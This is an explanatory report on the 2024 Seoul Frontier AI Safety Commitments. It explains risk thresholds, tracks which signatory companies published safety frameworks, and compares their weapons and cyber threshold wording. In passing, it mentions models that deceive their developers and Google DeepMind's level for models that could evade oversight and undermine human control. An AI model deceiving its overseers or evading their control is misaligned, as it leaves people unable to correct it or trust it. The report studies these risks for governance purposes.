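# Thresholds for intolerable AI risk after the 2024 Seoul commitments

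## What did AI companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported. The UK government published the official text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI policy documents, has a plain-text copy.

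Seoul was the second in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The companies promised that by the third, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework stating the point at which the risk from one of its models would be intolerable. Commitment II contains the promise about thresholds, and several of the other commitments depend on it. Commitment III covers the measures that keep risk within the thresholds, and Commitment IV covers what a company does when a model reaches one. Also in Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union made a parallel pledge to identify thresholds.

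A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides these frameworks into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance, meaning who in the company decides and who checks. Most frameworks use if-then commitments, in which the company states in advance what it will do if a specific condition is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests reveal that ability, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time.

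Fixing the condition beforehand helps protect against motivated reasoning, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once a finished model is waiting for release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this protection among the main arguments for thresholds. Setting the condition early also gives developers time to prepare safeguards, some of which take months to build and would be late if work began only when the danger was evident.

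Three companies already had safety frameworks when the summit opened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed late that year with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote a primer on the approach at about the same time, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, records that the drafters in Seoul took inspiration from all three frameworks. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia promised to follow the same practice, including several that had never published anything of the kind.

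### Commitment II, clause by clause

Commitment II opens with two things that companies "will" do and goes on to four that "should" accompany them.

The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would, "unless adequately mitigated", be "deemed intolerable". If a model crosses a threshold, the company may not accept it as it stands, but better safeguards can still make it acceptable, so the thresholds do not ban any model outright.

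The companies also promised to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds and to monitor how close it is to a breach. A pass-or-fail test after training would not satisfy this, because it would not measure that distance. Under Commitment I, they will carry out assessments throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

The wording is softer on outside input, saying that thresholds should draw on trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so OpenAI would naturally consult the US government and Zhipu.ai the Chinese government, even though an accident could harm people elsewhere. The clause partly answers the objection that a private firm has no special standing to decide how much danger the public should bear. Koessler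 and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, but the Seoul text gives governments an advisory role and leaves the decision to companies.

The thresholds should also align with international agreements to which a company's home government is a party. The text doesn't name any, but the Biological Weapons Convention would plausibly apply to any threshold on biological weapons.

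Finally, each company promised to explain how it decided on its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The examples narrow the meaning of phrases such as "severe harm", which can otherwise cover almost anything. The explanation lets outside readers see whether the company derived its thresholds from an estimate of danger, copied them from a competitor or simply chose them.

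### The promise not to build

Under Commitment IV, each company sets out what it will do if a model's risks "meet or exceed" the thresholds. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

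This was the strongest sentence in the document, and it appears near the top of the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models until their makers can make them safe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, spoke of "red lines". Both descriptions are fair to the wording. But Commitment IV has force only if the company has set a threshold under Commitment II that is clear enough to show when a model has crossed it, and the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is below that threshold.

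### What the text left open

Under the Seoul commitments, companies can choose how to define their thresholds. According to the definitions at the end of the document, a threshold can be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment "and/or other relevant risk factors". One company may name an ability its model must not have without extra protection, another may give a probability of disaster, and both keep the promise. The document does not require companies to use a common unit or to make their thresholds "interoperable". Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who heads the Center for Long-term AI, asked for interoperability on the day of the announcement, so that safety at one company would also mean something at another.

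The Seoul commitments set one condition for every threshold: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This condition is undemanding but useful. A company doesn't have to give a number, but it needs to define each threshold clearly enough that someone could determine whether a model has crossed it. The commitments don't specify whether that would be the company's own staff or an outsider with access to the model.

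The closing notes define "frontier AI", "home governments" and "thresholds", but not the key words "severe", "adequately" and "intolerable". Even the definition of frontier AI is imprecise, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues note that an earlier version read "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve, so a company that falls behind its rivals could argue that the commitments no longer cover its products, however capable they would have seemed in 2024.

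Because the science is young, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and give reasons. A company can therefore loosen a threshold without breaking its promise. Some flexibility was unavoidable, since nobody in May 2024 knew how to measure most of the risks, and a threshold fixed then might have been too strict or too lax. But this flexibility also means that the promise binds a company to its current threshold only until the next public update.

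The provisions on openness also allow exceptions. Under Commitment VII, a company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though it should still share them with trusted actors such as its home government. Under Commitment VIII, it explains how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the clause by saying so. The commitments include no inspections or penalties. Bengio welcomed the voluntary commitment but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

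### The basic terms, explained with a dam

Dam engineers have worked with explicit limits on risk for decades, and their practice helps explain the terms used in the AI frameworks. The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious damage. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) contain the figures that its engineers compare with the danger from each one. An owner could adopt those figures as limits for, say, a dam above a small town, where a collapse would kill ten people.

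A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. For this dam, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse per year. An AI company could similarly require that releasing a model raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills ten people by no more than 1 in 10,000.

*Expected harm* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Ten deaths times 1/10,000 comes to 0.001 deaths a year. The Bureau keeps this product constant as the stakes rise, so that where a collapse would kill 100 people, the guideline falls to 1 in 100,000 and the expected harm is again 0.001 deaths a year. If a dam could fail in several ways, engineers calculate the product for each and generally add them up:

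expected harm = (deaths₁ × probability₁) + (deaths₂ × probability₂) + …

Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It allows comparison between very different dangers, but a frequent small accident and a rare massacre can have the same expected harm. If an AI company reports only expected harm, readers cannot tell which of the two it means.

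*Risk tolerance* is the most risk an organisation says it will accept, ideally with both a severity and a probability. For the dam owner, it is the whole schedule: 1 in 10,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 100,000 for a hundred, and so on. Koessler and colleagues use "risk tolerance" and "risk threshold" interchangeably. Distinguishing them helps when reading AI frameworks, because a company can express a tolerance in general words without turning it into a limit that an estimate could exceed.

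A *capability threshold* is a limit on something a model can do, and reaching it triggers safeguards. It is like a mark on a dam wall at which the operator opens a gate. Its great advantage is that anyone can read it without knowing the probability of a collapse. But someone has to choose the mark's height, and it protects the town only if the risk below it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because tests of what a model can do are far more reliable than estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Capability thresholds have become the most common type in practice, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, though companies may not have worked out the risk at the thresholds they set.

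A *numeric threshold* is a value that a measurement can exceed, such as a water level of 40 metres. A *qualitative threshold* is described in words, such as an instruction to act when the water is dangerously high. In AI, a numeric threshold could be a score on a test, while a qualitative one could use a phrase such as "significantly help".

*Uplift* is the amount by which a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline. The dam example shows why the baseline matters. In 2019 the average US resident had a chance of about 0.009 of dying that year from any cause. Living below a dam that meets the Bureau's guideline adds at most 0.0001, about a ninetieth of that, and the Bureau uses this comparison to justify its figure. If 2 in 100 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 6 in 100 could with a model's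 help, the uplift is four percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. The same result can look small or alarming depending on which description is used.

The baseline can also change. The measured uplift of this year's model shrinks if novices in the comparison group can use last year's AI models as well as textbooks. Some frameworks contain a *marginal risk clause*, which lets a company judge its risk relative to what competitors have already released. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but no single model crosses a threshold.

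Uplift is only one part of a risk estimate. The Bureau's engineers break a failure into a chain of events and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the events before it. For example, if a great flood has a 1 in 100 chance per year, erosion then begins in 1 case out of 10, and the operators fail to stop it in 1 case out of 10, the annual chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. Uplift changes the probability of one event in such a chain. An AI company would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often something else would stop them.

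*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. Commitment IV works like a rule that a dam's owner may fill the reservoir only if the residual risk of collapse is below 1 in 10,000. If engineers put the chance of collapse at 1 in 2,000 before repairs and 1 in 20,000 afterwards, the second figure is the residual risk, and the owner may fill it. If no repair brings the chance below 1 in 10,000, the reservoir must stay empty.

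A model that has passed a capability threshold usually remains past it, however good its safeguards are. A company that has only capability thresholds therefore knows when to add protection but not when it has added enough. It also needs a criterion for how much risk may remain. The Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' frameworks makes this distinction, with one threshold that applies before safeguards and another that applies after them.

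Numbers do not settle every decision about dams. The Bureau usually estimates deaths from about 60 historical cases spanning a century, and it still calls its figures guidelines. Its decision-makers can leave a dam above the line if engineers make a well-founded written case against further work for now. The chief argument against asking AI developers for probabilities at this stage is that they have very little accident data. According to an OECD.AI article also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants in a discussion around the Paris summit countered that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

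### A checklist for Commitment II

Seven questions are enough to test a published framework against Commitment II. Question 2 comes from the closing definition of thresholds, and the others come from the commitment itself. Questions 1 and 3 cover what companies said they "will" do, while the other five are based on wording that uses "should".

1. Does the company state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated?
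2. Could someone establish whether a model has crossed that point?
3. Does the company assess whether its models have crossed it, and monitor how close they are?
4. Did trusted actors, including the home government where appropriate, contribute to the definition?
5. Does the threshold fit the international agreements that bind the home government?
6. Does the company explain how it decided on the threshold?
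7. Does it give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk?

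## Which companies published thresholds, and when?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework for severe risks, and nine of those frameworks contain a capability threshold. Both counts come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | Signed | First framework | Latest known version | Capability threshold, METR, December 2025 |
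|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1, by June 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | December 2023 (beta) | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Yes |
| Google | 21 May 2024 | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Yes |
| Naver | 21 May 2024 | 2024 | AI Safety Framework, first version | No |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, by June 2026 | Yes |
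| G42 | 21 May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, first version | Yes |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, first version | No |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | 8 February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, first version | Yes |
| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, first version | Yes |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Yes, but disputed |
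| IBM | 21 May 2024 | None (summary of existing practices) | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | 21 May 2024 | None for severe risks (on-device AI only) | – | – |
| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | 21 May 2024 | None | – | – |
| Magic | 7 February 2025 | 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy, first version | Yes |
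| Nvidia | 7 February 2025 | By December 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, first version | No |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | None | – | – |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | None | – | – |

Most of the exact dates come from METR's list of company policies. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* contains a copy of the list from March 2026. Anthropic and Meta have both replaced the versions that METR examined for its December count. By June 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, refers to Meta's new framework.

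### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, almost nine months after the first sixteen companies signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Naver published its framework later in 2024, according to the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So did Magic, which already had its policy when it signed. MLex describes Magic, a Californian start-up, as trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming.

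Most of the others published in the last week. Meta's framework came out on 3 February and Microsoft's on 8 February. METR appears to list the frameworks in order of publication, since its order matches every known date. If so, G42 and Cohere published between Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon published just after Microsoft. Google released version 2.0 of its framework in the same month.

Ten companies therefore had a finished framework by the deadline, nine of them from the original sixteen signatories. xAI had a draft, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates its final version to 20 August 2025, more than six months late. Nvidia comes last in METR's order and had published by December 2025. It would be harsh to judge Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI by the deadline, because they signed only three days before it, but MiniMax and 01.AI have had plenty of time to publish since.

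The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Only four of the sixteen original signatories had a framework at the end of 2024, and five more finished one within days of the summit. Publication almost stopped after the deadline. xAI completed its draft framework and Nvidia published one, but the original signatories that had no draft by the deadline still have not published a framework.

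### Why some counts say six and others eight

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, lists six companies that promised a framework and did not publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight such companies.

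METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts the same six companies in one group and describes IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre. Six companies therefore published nothing at all. Adding IBM and Samsung gives eight that published no framework for severe risks from frontier models, which were the specific subject of the Seoul promise.

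The Seoul text defines the frontier loosely enough that some of the eight might argue their models fall outside it, but Z.ai would probably struggle to make that argument. In August 2026 the company said it would delay the public release of the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The weights are the files needed to run the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. A safety framework is supposed to settle this kind of decision in advance. Because Z.ai had not published a threshold, outsiders could not tell which test results would have led it to extend the delay or keep the weights private.

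Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and neither is known to have published one since. The most recent count for the other six is in a paper Zhang and colleagues presented that month.

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework of its own. Indifference to extreme risks is not an obvious explanation in Z.ai's case, because its chief executive signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The company does, however, leave much of the subject to the Chinese authorities, which the institute's reviewers criticised as "complete passivity". Chinese companies also have a template they could use. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia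 AI, a social enterprise, released in July 2025 for developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

Mistral's position is different because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have written a framework that only regulators can read. That would have some safety value, but it would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish one.

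### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, an American group that monitors technology companies, made the first systematic check. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade based on whether the company had published the policy it promised, how good the policy was as written, and any evidence on whether the company was following it.

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February, nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, breaks this result down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that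 had fallen short.

The tracker did not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, which had only just signed. The original signatories without a framework for severe risks were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, presumably the six that failed. SaferAI's figure is also six, but only by coincidence.

Tyler Johnston, who founded and runs the Midas Project, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated view. The tracker's finding that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, is more informative than the grades. If six companies still "fully met" the commitments, a company could get full marks for including all the promised parts, even if no one could use them to predict what it would do. The Midas Project did credit several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,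 with addressing the dangers that safety experts worry about most, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

Johnston also had a more basic objection to Meta's and Google's frameworks. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google said its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked where the Seoul commitments allowed a company to abandon its promises if rivals did worse or if keeping them was bad for business. In his view, a policy with such a clause may be a useful statement of intent, but it does not fulfil a commitment, and companies should label it accordingly.

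The closest thing to a reply is in Google's own framework, where the company describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and argues that some protections do much less for society if only one company adopts them. This is a reasonable point about security. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a competitor, heavy spending to protect Google's model prevents little harm. But it doesn't answer Johnston, because Commitment IV contains no exception for what competitors do. A company that thinks acting alone is futile could have declined to sign, or asked for that exception in Seoul.

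### A framework without a threshold

A framework can describe how a company tests its models, protects them from theft and assigns responsibility for decisions, yet set no threshold for what result would be too dangerous. METR found deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

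Cohere's omission is partly deliberate. Its framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or replicating on their own. Its reason, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, is that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity". This criticism of the evidence is fair, but Commitment II still called for companies to set thresholds.

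METR found that Naver's framework has conditions for halting the deployment of a model and that Nvidia's has conditions for halting development. Neither framework has a capability threshold to indicate when to halt.

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not automatically break their Seoul commitments by setting no capability threshold, since they could have set a risk threshold instead. But Stelling and colleagues judged that all twelve companies, including these three, had defined their risk tolerance poorly.

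A company can also get a "yes" in METR's count for a loosely defined threshold. Magic qualifies with what it calls "high-level, illustrative capability levels", and it promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models. These levels are closer to a plan for a threshold than to a threshold an outsider could check.

xAI is the disputed case. METR includes it, quoting a line in which the company says that its framework outlines "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures". According to Stelling and colleagues, however, the draft had specific capability thresholds and the final version removed them. Both accounts could be right, since a number can limit how a model behaves, for example how often it answers forbidden questions, without limiting what it is able to do. On a strict definition of capability threshold, the count would then be eight of twelve.

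To act on the promise not to "develop or deploy" a model that is too dangerous, a company needs a threshold, conditions for halting development, and conditions for halting deployment. According to METR's tables, six of the twenty signatories had all three in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Magic had conditions only for halting development. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026.

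## How do companies define intolerable risk in words?

Most companies that published thresholds described either something a model could do or a kind of harm it could contribute to. Companies keep revising the wording. Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its policy on 8 July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. By then, OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

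A full definition would state who the model helps, what they could do with and without it, and how much harm would follow. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons has most of these elements. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR quotes, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the baseline does not change as models improve. The definition does not specify how much assistance counts as "meaningful" or how many people the resulting weapon could kill.

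### What the model can do

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. The boundary depends on what counts as new. If a model did in an afternoon what now takes a team of skilled hackers a year, readers would disagree about whether the danger was new or an existing one sped up.

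Microsoft uses four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the levels differ mainly in who gets help and how novel the weapon is. At the medium level, the model gives some assistance to an expert with a doctorate who wants to develop a known weapon. At the high level, it gives "meaningful uplift" to that expert on a novel weapon, or to someone with a scientific or technical education on a known one. At the critical level, it gives the expert uplift on a novel weapon that is "highly dangerous", or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one. The order makes sense because more people could carry out an attack if it required less skill. But Microsoft states no baseline for the uplift at the high and critical levels, and it isn't obvious which novel weapons of this type would not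 be highly dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. The threshold for known weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not give a baseline for measuring that help.

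Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons far more exactly. The model would have to help a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, by replacing a kind of specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm must be at least as bad as COVID-19. An assessor would know what evidence to look for, even if it were hard to collect. Anthropic last revised this threshold in May 2026, to match more closely the threat it was concerned about.

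### What harm would follow

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to make one of those paths possible. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote defines the baseline for measuring uplift as a world without generative AI.

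A definition based on expected harm is closer to what the public has reason to care about than a pure capability threshold is, because it doesn't count a model whose alarming skill would add no harm. It is also harder to apply, because an assessor has to estimate the expected harm and then decide whether it is "severe".

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels. For weapons, this tier covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the earlier trigger but objects that the company doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Two assessors who agreed that a model could help someone kill 200 people might still place it in different tiers.

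Another new level concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. It applies when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. A model can therefore reach this level because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe, whereas the weapons level requires evidence that the model adds to harm. The GovAI researcher calls the definition notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level, although this may be the most important of the lower levels to get right.

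Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills, and one scenario for it involved a small group that could consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the framework's three risk levels. Meta could release a moderate-risk model, which gave no significant uplift towards a scenario. It would not release a high-risk model, which gave significant uplift but could not "uniquely enable" the scenario. If a model could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development.

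"Uniquely enable" is a demanding condition. Read literally, it excludes any attack that criminals could carry out in some other way, even a slower and more expensive one. It is also unclear whether a competitor's model counts as another way, because Meta's phrase "frontier AI" could mean the technology in general or the particular model under test. If it means the particular model, only the first company to reach a dangerous capability could cross the critical threshold.

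Meta's 2026 framework uses a looser test, whether a model "substantially contributes to" a threat scenario. More models would meet this test, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible. But assessors now have to decide how large a contribution is substantial, which they mostly didn't have to do when the test used the word "uniquely".

### How much protection is enough?

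Companies are vaguer about how much risk may remain after safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that could help attackers once safeguards have reduced that risk "to an acceptable level", but it doesn't say what level is acceptable. It does list the factors it will consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often related incidents have happened and what other public models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

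The baseline therefore changes partway through the process. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it has reached a weapons or cyber threshold. It can then compare the same model with competitors' products to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model could cross the threshold and still qualify for release with modest safeguards if a competitor had already released a similar model with weaker ones.

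Anthropic's standard is more concrete. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic must also explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the risk it tolerates may depend on how much good it expects a model to do.

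### Cyber thresholds side by side

Cyberattacks are a good subject for comparison because most of the large developers have written a threshold for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on two dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out entire attacks without human intervention. The companies' definitions have less in common. The table uses the wording that the Forum collected in January 2026. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened target has strong defences.

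| Threshold | Who is helped | Compared with what | To do what | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Not stated, beyond "existing bottlenecks" | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone, since the model needs little or no human help | Not stated | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Not stated |
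| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | A world without generative AI | Carry out high-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 (2025) | Not stated | Other ways of doing it, if "uniquely" implies this | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish | The break-in is itself the outcome |
| Microsoft, High | A low-to-medium-skilled actor | Not stated | Create and conduct cyberattacks | High disruption or destruction, including to critical infrastructure |
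| Amazon | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Other publicly available research or tools | Discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not stated |

None of the six definitions includes all four elements: a person, a baseline, a task and a harm. Amazon's comes close but leaves out the harm, and its baseline moves as public tools improve. Microsoft includes a harm in its definition of the high risk level but not the critical level, which a model reaches if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities".

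The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all the companies in the table, acknowledges that developers have to judge what counts as "significant" uplift and that experts have reached only limited agreement on best practice in security. Most frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally don't discuss how a model would help a well-funded, expert group, although such groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. It is also unclear how to compare a small uplift for thousands of novices with a large one for a single attacker.

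### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company tests a new model on a simulated corporate network. The machines have up-to-date software, but no security staff are watching. The model is told only to copy a particular database. It breaks in, moves from machine to machine and takes the data, using known techniques throughout. No one has shown that criminals with access to this model would do more damage than they already do.

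*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), draws on an evaluation in which AI agents attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues call the evaluation the best public proxy for the abilities that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but say it doesn't directly estimate success in real crime. One reason for caution is that the test network had no defenders.

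The model would probably reach OpenAI's High level, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to cyber operations, "including by automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The definition does not require demonstrated damage. The main dispute would be whether a network without defenders is reasonably hardened. The model would probably not reach the Critical level, because it found no zero-day exploits and used no novel strategy.

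In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold, citing benchmark results and expert assessments, not an estimate of real-world losses. The company still had to exercise judgement, because the threshold refers to exploits in "many" hardened critical systems and the framework does not specify how many are enough. OpenAI's examples came from browser software and an operating system.

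OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. Its equivalent of High is Tier 2, which repeats the language about bottlenecks but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence of what a small organisation would gain. But OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did, so Tier 2 is still the more likely classification.

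The evidence does not establish that the model has reached Google DeepMind's Cyber uplift level 1. The company would need reason to expect additional harm on a severe scale, and a successful run on an undefended network reveals little about how many attackers would use the model, how often they would beat real defenders or what they would do next. Two assessors could estimate these differently and disagree about whether the model qualifies.

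The result could still trigger one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The company would then examine the model more closely and prepare a response. It tracks a level below critical for weapons risk, but not for cyber risk.

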